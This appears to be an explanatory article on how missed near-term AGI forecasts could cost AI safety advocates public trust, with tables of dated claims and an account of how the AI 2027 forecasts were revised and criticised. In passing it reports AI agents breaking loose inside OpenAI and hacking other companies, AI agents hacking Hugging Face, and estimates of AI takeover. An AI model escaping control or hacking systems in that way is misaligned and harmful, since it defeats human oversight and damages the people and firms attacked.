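# How failed near-term AGI predictions could damage the credibility of AI safety

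## What is the worry about failed AGI predictions?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Many people in the field think that AGI, or the stronger systems they expect to follow it, could escape human control and kill much or all of humanity. Some have also predicted when AGI will arrive, and many of their dates fall in the late 2020s. Others never named a year, though the public often assumes they did.

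The worry is that if the predicted years pass without AGI, governments, funders and voters might decide that the people who warned them were wrong about the danger as well as the date. They might then stop listening, possibly just before the danger becomes real. This loss of trust is called the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The boy was lying, but the people discussed here mostly mean what they say, and the effect can also follow false alarms, which are sincere warnings of things that then fail to happen.

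### What would count as AGI

Whether a prediction of AGI has failed depends on what "AGI" meant in that prediction, and people use the term for quite different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the term as a "constantly moving goalpost". They propose measuring progress towards AGI with the tests that psychologists give people, on a scale where 100% represents the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale, and GPT-5,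 released in August 2025, scored 57%.

The definition of AGI can change the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median predicted year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Forecasters also use "AGI" to refer to different stages of development and adoption. A company might have AGI running internally in 2027 and sell it in 2029, with no visible effect on productivity figures until 2035. Someone who had predicted "AGI by 2027" would have been right, but nearly everyone following the news at the end of 2027 would have thought they were wrong. The ambiguity also makes it easier for forecasters whose predictions did fail to deny that they failed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in the first post of her Substack newsletter (2025) that "AGI" tends to confuse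 more than it clarifies. She mostly uses "human-level AI" instead, and sees it as an advantage that the term sounds vaguer.

### The most likely year and the fifty-fifty year

A timeline, in this field, is someone's estimate of when AGI or another milestone will arrive. Properly it is a spread of probabilities over years, and a single year pulled out of the spread can mislead. Here is an invented forecast, as someone might have held it at the start of 2026:

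| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 11% | 35% |
| 2029 | 9% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 (4% a year) | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2050 | 16% | 88% |
| After 2050, or never | 12% | |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027. The median year is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster can truthfully tell a journalist that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, while also giving a 76% chance that 2027 will end without it.

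If it does go by and the forecaster learns nothing else in the meantime, removing the first two rows and rescaling the rest puts the mode at 2028 and the median at 2033. The calculation is valid, but to outsiders it looks like a prophet postponing the end of the world. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post, Valentine (2025) predicted that people in 2028 would find their timelines a little longer than they had thought, with AGI still just around the corner. Valentine repeated a friend's comparison of this pattern to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops.

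The gap between mode and median has already caused trouble with a real forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI overtakes people within a few years. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. By then, the year in the title had reached far more people than the note was likely to reach.

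A dated claim is a public statement that ties AGI, or a catastrophe from AI, to a year or period. Such claims differ in how they can fail. The AI company Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", a prediction that can turn out wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which may still have been true even if it does not arrive that year. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. If that has not happened by 2036, his estimate may still have been a good one.

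### Who is speaking

At least four kinds of people make or inspire these claims. The heads of AI companies are the most vocal. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Those companies need investors, and predicting AGI soon helps attract them, though such predictions are sometimes also warnings. Sarma and colleagues see a circularity in this, because the firms that spend the most on AI often make the boldest claims about when it will pay off.

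Forecasters, such as the small AI Futures Project behind *AI 2027*, publish models and probabilities and revise them in public. Safety researchers in universities, non-profit groups and AI companies work on the dangers themselves, and many of them think the date doesn't matter. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (Lovely, 2025), a collection of interviews in MIT Technology Review, that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Campaigners include the protest group Stop AI, whose members have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. One of their posters, which gives no year, reads "AI will kill us all".

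The categories overlap. Amodei runs an AI company and warns of catastrophe, and Hubinger works there as a safety researcher. Still, the differences matter a great deal for deciding who was wrong if 2027 or 2030 passes without AGI, and outsiders have little reason to keep track of them. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) groups the AI Futures Project, Hubinger and Stop AI as "AI prophets of doom", though it later contrasts the researchers' clinical tone with the protesters' desperation.

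*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign site Pull the Plug, goes much further. It begins with Hubinger and with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic because he feared human extinction. It then cites against such "Tech Bros" several failed predictions that neither Coxon nor Hubinger made: Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg's predictions about the metaverse, and Elon Musk's about putting a man on Mars.

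The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, but he rejects AGI timelines of two or three years. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that talk of imminent AGI has already done harm by making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. His complaint doesn't depend on a predicted date passing without AGI, but it shows that "safety advocates", the people who argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that this calls for action now, disagree about when AGI will arrive.

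### From a missed date to lost trust

A failed AGI prediction does damage only if several other things follow, and any of them might not. People have to notice the failure and blame safety advocates as a group, not just the person who made the prediction. They then have to trust the group's other warnings less, and that loss of trust has to stop a law from passing or a grant from being renewed.

The worry assumes that people will agree a prediction has failed, and they may not. AGI has so many definitions that some people will say it has already arrived while others say it is still far off.

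People may also not care to check whether the predictions failed. Most predictions are forgotten, and it is hard to hold someone to an old forecast in a year full of startling AI news. But *AI 2027* has its year in its title, and Valentine wrote the 2025 post specifically so that people could link to it in 2028. Valentine describes the post as "loosely like a collective stop loss order". Investors use a stop loss order to sell a share once it falls to a set price.

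If near-term AGI predictions fail, the blame could fall on AI companies, which made similar predictions with far more money behind them, but some fear it will spread to AI safety. One contributor to *Some supporters of AI Safety may overestimate the imminence of AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that outsiders were starting to associate AI safety with the belief that AGI is imminent. The contributor warned that if an AI investment bubble burst, this association could damage the field's credibility "seriously if not irrevocably". Jones's article suggests that a hostile writer, at least, can easily extend the blame in this way.

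The worry is that failed predictions would lose the trust of people who were half-persuaded, such as an official who took the warnings seriously enough to risk some of their reputation on them, or a journalist who covered them. Failed predictions can't reduce trust among people who never had any, like the audience at a book talk who laughed when Wennerberg asked why the activists who fear extinction and the protesters who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other.

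Even then, policy may stand on other legs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise and the capacity to test AI systems whatever they believe about timelines, and a missed date gives no reason to scrap a testing laboratory. An emergency measure that a minister sold on a two-year deadline would be in much more trouble. (The forum contributor saw the opposite danger as well. Policymakers seldom take strong action over something they expect in several decades, so refusing to mention near dates has its own price.)

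Made-up numbers can illustrate how much the breaks matter. If each of the four steps after the miss had a 70% chance of following from the one before it, a missed date would lead to weaker policy about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The steps are probably correlated, though. A crash in AI stocks would make the miss hard to overlook and easy to blame on everybody at once, and it would give politicians a reason to turn to other issues.

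### Who has voiced the worry

The worry arose before most of the predicted dates for AGI were proposed. In 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives had begun to warn publicly of extinction, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum cautioned about press coverage of AI risk. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety.) The writer feared that the warnings had succeeded too early, estimating that AI that could threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30.

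The note then described an imagined 2028. AI has brought benefits and many ordinary harms but has not caused human extinction, and the alarm of 2023 looks a bit silly. People remember it the way they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that warned of economic and ecological collapse. But the period of greatest danger is only beginning. Safety advocates need political leaders' support more than ever, and those leaders remember how foolish their predecessors looked. The writer advised advocates to say openly that nobody knows when such AI will come and that it may well take more than a decade, and to explain why the work has to start anyway. The writer also urged them to think ahead about the politicians who had spoken up and might come to regret it.

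One reader replied that even if dangerous systems were decades off, AI in 2033 would be so impressive that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. The writer called this a strong counter-argument and judged it plausible to likely. Another reader also expected striking progress, but argued that if AI is impressive, useful and apparently harmless, the public will be even surer that the "doomers" were wrong and had held up something wonderful. This disagreement about what the public would infer from progress in AI recurs throughout the subject.

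GPT-5's disappointing reception had made the question less hypothetical by the time Lovely's interviews came out in December 2025. Toner told him that she feared a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment" if the aggressive dates failed. She expected the loss of credibility to extend to people who worry about AI safety but had never given short timelines. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, expected that if 2027 comes and life still looks fairly normal, people will feel that their whole worldview has been falsified. He seems to mean believers as well as doubters, in which case the movement could also lose its own supporters. Both are guessing how other people will react, but they spend much of their time explaining AI risk to outsiders.

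As of December 2026, most of the predicted dates have not yet passed, and AI is advancing fast. In November the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the AI-driven speed-up is therefore five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects similar revisions by other well-known observers, and notes that many sceptics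 remain. The quiet 2028 that the forum writer imagined looks much less likely than it did in 2023. But more people have now publicly predicted 2027, and they are not certain. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

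## Which open predictions are most exposed, and when do they fall due?

Most of the open predictions that could embarrass safety advocates fall due in 2027, several in November and December. *AI 2027* is the most exposed. Two well-known safety researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, have given substantial probabilities to a catastrophe, or to superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything), by November 2027. The heads of AI companies have made bolder predictions for around the same time, but safety advocates would probably get less blame if those failed. Evan Hubinger's much-publicised warning doesn't fall due until 2036.

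### What makes a prediction exposed

A prediction's exposure is the credibility its author and others could lose if the date passes without the predicted event. It depends on at least five things.

One factor in how exposed a prediction is is how soon it falls due. In November 2027, people will still remember a prediction made in November 2026, and its author will probably still be speaking for the field. People may forget a forecast for 2036 before it falls due, and its author has time to revise it.

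A prediction's exposure also depends on whether people can tell that the event hasn't happened. They can tell with human extinction, but they may argue for years about whether AGI has arrived. A vague endpoint also hurts forecasters who turn out to be right, because nobody ever has to admit it.

A prediction's exposure also depends on its stated probability. If the predicted event doesn't happen, someone who gave it 90% either forecast badly or was unlucky, while someone who gave it 10% expected that result. Many public warnings contain only "could" or "might" instead of a number, so readers supply their own.

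Prominence matters because a date in a title or headline reaches many people who never see the qualifications underneath. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The headline of Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) presented this as Coxon's own warning. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, by contrast, included both Hubinger's probability and his ten-year period in its headline about the same events.

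Finally, people may blame the AI industry rather than safety advocates. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article in the British magazine Prospect, attributes the extinction story to the industry. Readers who agree would blame OpenAI and Anthropic if 2030 passed uneventfully. But some of that blame would still fall on AI safety, because people like Hubinger and Amodei belong to both camps.

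### Predictions due in 2027

The first prediction to fall due is the one Anthropic gave the US government, that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone on long tasks, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic gave no probability. AI may reach that standard in mathematics well before it does in laboratory biology, so in spring 2027 people will be able to argue either that the prediction came true or that it failed. If they decide it failed, Anthropic is the obvious target for criticism because it has products to sell.

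Two warnings from September 2026 fall due between March and September 2027. After hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If no swarm has done this by September 2027, it will be hard to know whether one could have. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) also quotes Coxon's hardly testable prediction, made on television the next day, that AI capabilities would be "quite scary" in six months to a year.

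Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Atlantic in August 2025 that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". He could reasonably say this came true a year early. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Someone who took Tegmark to be predicting a catastrophe would still count the prediction as failed if none happens by August 2027.

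Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". That is compatible with a probability well below 50%, but people usually shorten it to a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2027. Elon Musk made a firmer prediction in January 2026, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. In 2024 he had said 2025. Musk has missed so many dates on various subjects that another miss might do little harm to anyone else, although Jones has already used Musk's Mars prediction against Coxon.

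Shlegeris's estimate is much more specific. In a post from November 2026 that Wennerberg quotes, he put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year AI misalignment would "prevent you from going about life normally". (AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers didn't intend.) That could mean that you were dead or enslaved, or that a war or a released bioweapon had disrupted your life. The event is broad, but in November 2027 anyone will easily be able to tell whether it has happened.

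Paul Christiano heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions that would slow them. The rest of the interview's title, "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", omits both the one-in-three estimate and the condition that development doesn't slow down.

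Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, an article for the technology site Futurism, went further, writing that a coin toss might be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". In the remark Wilkins quotes, Christiano offered "something like a coin flip" for the fastest possible development, and named no period. Wilkins also attributes the 20% sentence, nearly word for word, to Christiano. It is probably Shlegeris's, because Wennerberg had attributed a longer version to Shlegeris five days earlier. If November 2027 passes uneventfully, Shlegeris's 20% estimate may be misremembered as a definite prediction by Christiano.

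The *AI 2027* team's latest forecast, of AI that can replace a company's research staff, falls due about six weeks later, at the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues again put the date in the title, predicting that the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, will happen "in 2027 after all".

### Predictions for the end of the decade and after

Company heads set the next deadlines. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In October 2025 he announced a goal to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, adding that OpenAI might totally fail to reach it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%, using a strict definition that requires all the cognitive abilities people have. A miss would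 hardly count against Hassabis, since he gave it even odds.

Coxon is in a more awkward position, because he has made or passed on several statements with time frames and journalists mix them up. His post on X reported what other people believe. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) attributed the belief to Coxon himself, although in the CNN interview that the article summarises he said that today's AI is no threat to civilisation and that the rate of improvement frightened him. Two days later he gave his own estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check. TMZ reported this under the headline *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026), although his estimate doesn't specify when extinction would happen.

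Replying to Coxon's post, Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His estimate is for "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. The similar-sounding "the end of the decade" in Coxon's post comes in 2029 or 2030. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. That part of the post doesn't depend on a date, and it may matter more to policymakers than the percentage. The post drew more than 37 million views.

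Gary Marcus responded to Coxon the day after the CNN interview, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026). He paraphrases Coxon as saying that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus defends Coxon against personal smears and values his testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but sees little reason to believe that those people understand how the world works outside their technical field. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how this would kill every last person. He says he has never seen anyone from that camp answer this question with sophistication, and he thinks they know nothing about how wars work.

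Marcus's title denies that AI "is going to" kill everyone by 2030, a stronger claim than Coxon made. Someone who believed Coxon's 10% over ten years could agree with the title and still want AI development to stop. The argument about mechanism is better and doesn't depend on dates. If it is right, the risk is very low in 2040 too, and reaching 2030 without a catastrophe wouldn't show that it is right. Still, a well-known scientist has now put 2030 in a headline alongside Coxon's warning, and people will be able to find it when that year comes.

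Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley make the starkest claim and attach no year to it. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. They also co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position. *The Problem* holds that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Bensinger and colleagues would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

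A claim like this has no deadline. To refute it, someone would have to build superintelligence with something like today's methods, and people would have to survive. Geoffrey Irving also gives no date in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), which puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. But people can still attach a date to an undated claim. Yudkowsky and colleagues opened their anniversary post about the book with a joke about celebrating still being alive, and someone unfamiliar with the book might easily think it had predicted they would be dead by then.

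Yudkowsky has one wager with a date. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. At a real return of 5% a year, $100 grows to about $189 in thirteen years, so Yudkowsky would break even if he gave the end of the world only about a 6% chance. But few people will do that calculation in 2030, and without it the bet looks like a forecast that the world will probably end.

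The table lists the claims by date. The ratings in the last three columns are judgements, and the last column rates how much of the blame for a miss would fall on safety advocates.

| Falls due | Claim | Stated probability | How easily people could recognise a miss | Prominence of the date | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Anthropic: "country of geniuses" | None; "expects" | Medium | Medium | Medium |
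| March–September 2027 | Amodei: AI swarms able to take over the internet | None; "my worry" | Low | High | Medium |
| March–September 2027 | Coxon: "quite scary" capabilities | None; "I expect" | Very low | High | High |
| August 2027 | Tegmark: AI that people could lose control of | None | Low | Medium | High |
| November 2027 | Shlegeris: misaligned AI disrupts normal life | About 20% | High | High, under another name | High |
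| November 2027 | Christiano: superintelligence | About 33% without a slowdown | Medium | High | High |
| November 2027 | Christiano: AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% | High | High | High |
| End of 2027 | *AI 2027* team: AI replaces research staff | "Likely" without a slowdown | Medium | Very high | Very high |
| End of 2027 | Aschenbrenner: AGI | None; "strikingly plausible" | Medium | Medium | Medium |
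| End of 2027 | Musk: AI smarter than any human | None; near certain | Medium | Medium | Low |
| January 2029 | Altman: AGI | None; "probably" | Medium | Low | Low |
| End of 2029 or 2030 | AI builders, as Coxon reports them: AI kills everyone | None; "could" | High | Very high | Very high |
| End of 2029 or 2030 | Hassabis: AGI | About 50% | Medium | Low | Low |
| September 2031 | Coxon, in Marcus's paraphrase: humans gone | None; "might" | High | High | High |
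| September 2036 | Hubinger: AI kills everyone | More than 10% | High | High | High |
| September 2036 | Coxon: extinction | 10% if companies don't change course | High | Medium | High |
| No date | Yudkowsky and Soares: extinction if anyone builds superintelligence | None; "expected outcome" | Can't miss a date | None | High |
| No date | Irving: everyone dies because of AI | About 50% | Can't miss a date | None | High |

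*AI 2027* is the most exposed, since it falls due soon, is prominent, and is firmly associated with safety advocates in the public mind. Shlegeris's and Christiano's predictions are next. The claim in Coxon's post may become the most exposed as 2030 approaches. Coxon was reporting other people's beliefs, but that probably won't protect him.

### Why one quiet year proves so little

If the 10% risk in Hubinger's estimate is spread evenly over the ten years, it comes to about 1% a year, so Hubinger would give humanity a 99% chance of surviving 2027. Someone who thinks the idea is absurd would say 100%. Both expect humanity to survive 2027, so its survival would be only weak evidence about who is right. If the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet, the risk in each of the early years is below 1%, and surviving one of them is even weaker evidence.

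Shlegeris takes a bigger risk. He gives an ordinary year an 80% chance, while a sceptic gives it nearly 100%. An ordinary year therefore counts somewhat in the sceptic's favour, even though Shlegeris also thinks it is the most likely outcome.

Nobody will be around to see an extinction forecast come true, so every one that people can look back on will have missed, including the well-judged ones. A forecaster who gives 10% chances to ordinary events can build a good record if about one in ten of them happens, but a record of extinction forecasts can only look worse as the misses accumulate.

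People rarely record the probabilities attached to predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website whose address alludes to the boy who cried wolf, marks each prediction as "open" or "closed (falsified)". One closed prediction is from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which allows for a nearly even chance that it wouldn't be built by then. The site also lists Yudkowsky's early guesses alongside predictions by Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Masayoshi Son, so a casual visitor sees a long list of people who were wrong about AI. If its editors apply the same rule to Shlegeris and nothing terrible happens, his 20% prediction will count as falsified in November 2027.

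### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Several of these forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", Christiano's one-in-three estimate is for a world that doesn't slow down, and Coxon's 10% applies if AI companies don't get things in check. If developers do slow down, such a forecast is neither right nor wrong.

Developers might well slow down. Amodei called on the industry to do so in September 2026, and Ma reports that Altman agreed and hinted at a pact among the leading companies.

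A conditional forecast can also mislead people about what its author expects. A forecaster might give AGI by the end of 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and think a slowdown 40% likely. Her overall probability would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. She would think that AGI probably won't arrive by then, but people would repeat the 60% figure.

Forecasters will find it hard to use a slowdown as an excuse even when it is valid. If a handful of companies each delay a few models by a few months, forecasters will be tempted to call that a substantial slowdown, and their critics will call it moving the goalposts. It would help if forecasters said now how long a delay would void the forecast. The warnings might also cause the slowdown themselves, in which case they would have worked as intended but would look just like false alarms to outsiders.

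### When one forecast misses, others may miss too

If five independent predictions each have a 50% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That leaves about a 97% chance that at least one fails and gives critics a failed prediction to quote.

Predictions about AI aren't independent, though. If all five claims are about the same event, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one miss falls to 50%, while the chance that all five miss rises from 3% to 50%.

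Reality is somewhere in between. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each claim has an 80% chance of coming true if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each claim still has a 50% chance overall.

| How the five claims are related | At least one misses | All five miss | Average number of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97% | 3% | 2.5 |
| Partly correlated | 84% | 16% | 2.5 |
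| All about the same event | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |

The average number of misses is the same in every row, but correlation makes it more likely that the predictions all succeed or all fail. If they all failed, the damage would probably be far greater than from a few scattered misses. People would also be misled into counting five separate mistakes when the five forecasters had all made the same one.

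The claims about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027 look strongly correlated. If the automation of AI research stalls, the predictions in *AI 2027* and those of Aschenbrenner and Musk could all fail within weeks of each other, along with the scenario Christiano gave a one-in-three chance. The catastrophe claims are less closely tied to these. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence requires superintelligence, but very capable AI could arrive without causing a catastrophe. AI might replace a company's entire research staff in 2027 while Shlegeris's readers still go to work as usual in November. Many people would then conclude that safety advocates had been wrong about the danger, even though they had been right about the timing of AI progress.

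## What happened when the authors of AI 2027 changed their dates?

*AI 2027* pushed its forecasts back by several years during 2025, then brought them forward again during 2026, returning to 2027 in November that year. Critics treated the first change as a failure, although 2027 had not yet arrived. Few forecasters have left such a full public record of changing their minds, so *AI 2027* is the best-documented example of how people react when a dated AI forecast moves.

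### What the authors believed when they published

When the team began writing in mid-2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo later explained in a comment on Mowshowitz's post *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that it was "too late to rewrite the whole thing to happen a year later". The team still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. Mowshowitz reports in *AI 144 Thanks for the Models*, a November 2025 issue of his newsletter, that the team put the chance of powerful AI by 2027 at roughly 30% and Kokotajlo put it at about 40%, though even Kokotajlo thought the story was probably too early.

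*AI 2027* quietly disclosed in a front-page footnote that its authors' medians were "somewhat longer" than the scenario's date, but it didn't give any years. Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The story as a whole was far less likely than its date. On episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explained that the authors chose what seemed most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. They gave the specific goals that the AIs develop in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If someone gave the timing a 35% chance and the goals 15%, and the two were independent, the combination would have about a 5% chance (0.35 × 0.15 ≈ 0.05), before accounting for any other details.

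### Later, then earlier

The authors' Automated Coder (AC) milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is reached when the company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. When the authors forecast AGI, they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

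The table draws on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and on the authors' later updates. The dates are medians except where the table gives a probability.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (TED-AI) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
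| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the whole team) | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the whole team) |

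Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025, after correcting the team's model and seeing evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. By November he had moved it to 2035, based on early results from the model's replacement, the AI Futures Model, which the team published in December.

Then AI improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected. METR measures this ability with a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He had also cut the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

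In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x, and that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction, which would move the arrival to roughly November 2027, six months earlier.

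The authors were open about their uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. The authors also announced that their forecasts would now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They had been unclear about this before, and some of them had been assuming the opposite, so the forecasts in the earlier and later rows of the table don't all rest on the same assumption.

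### The critique of the model

The most detailed criticism came early, in June 2025, from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. AI 2027 was published with research supplements, including a simulation to forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder (a slightly stricter milestone than the Automated Coder). titotal reviewed the code and concluded that the model's structure was highly questionable and had very little empirical support.

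One example concerns the growth of time horizons. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. The sum of all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

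The curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever horizon AI starts with. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but found no good argument for choosing this one.

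The AI 2027 team took the critique fairly well. Lifland checked it for factual errors before it was published. The team dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve and apologised for publicising a graph that didn't represent what the model typically produced, but they still disagreed with the critique about the method in general. Lifland had never fully trusted the model. In April 2025 it gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030.

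This objection is more serious than any complaint about the title, because the model behind the forecast could be poor even if AGI arrived in 2027. But the objection takes some mathematics to follow, and the public argument later that year was mostly about the date in the title.

### "Officially been postponed"

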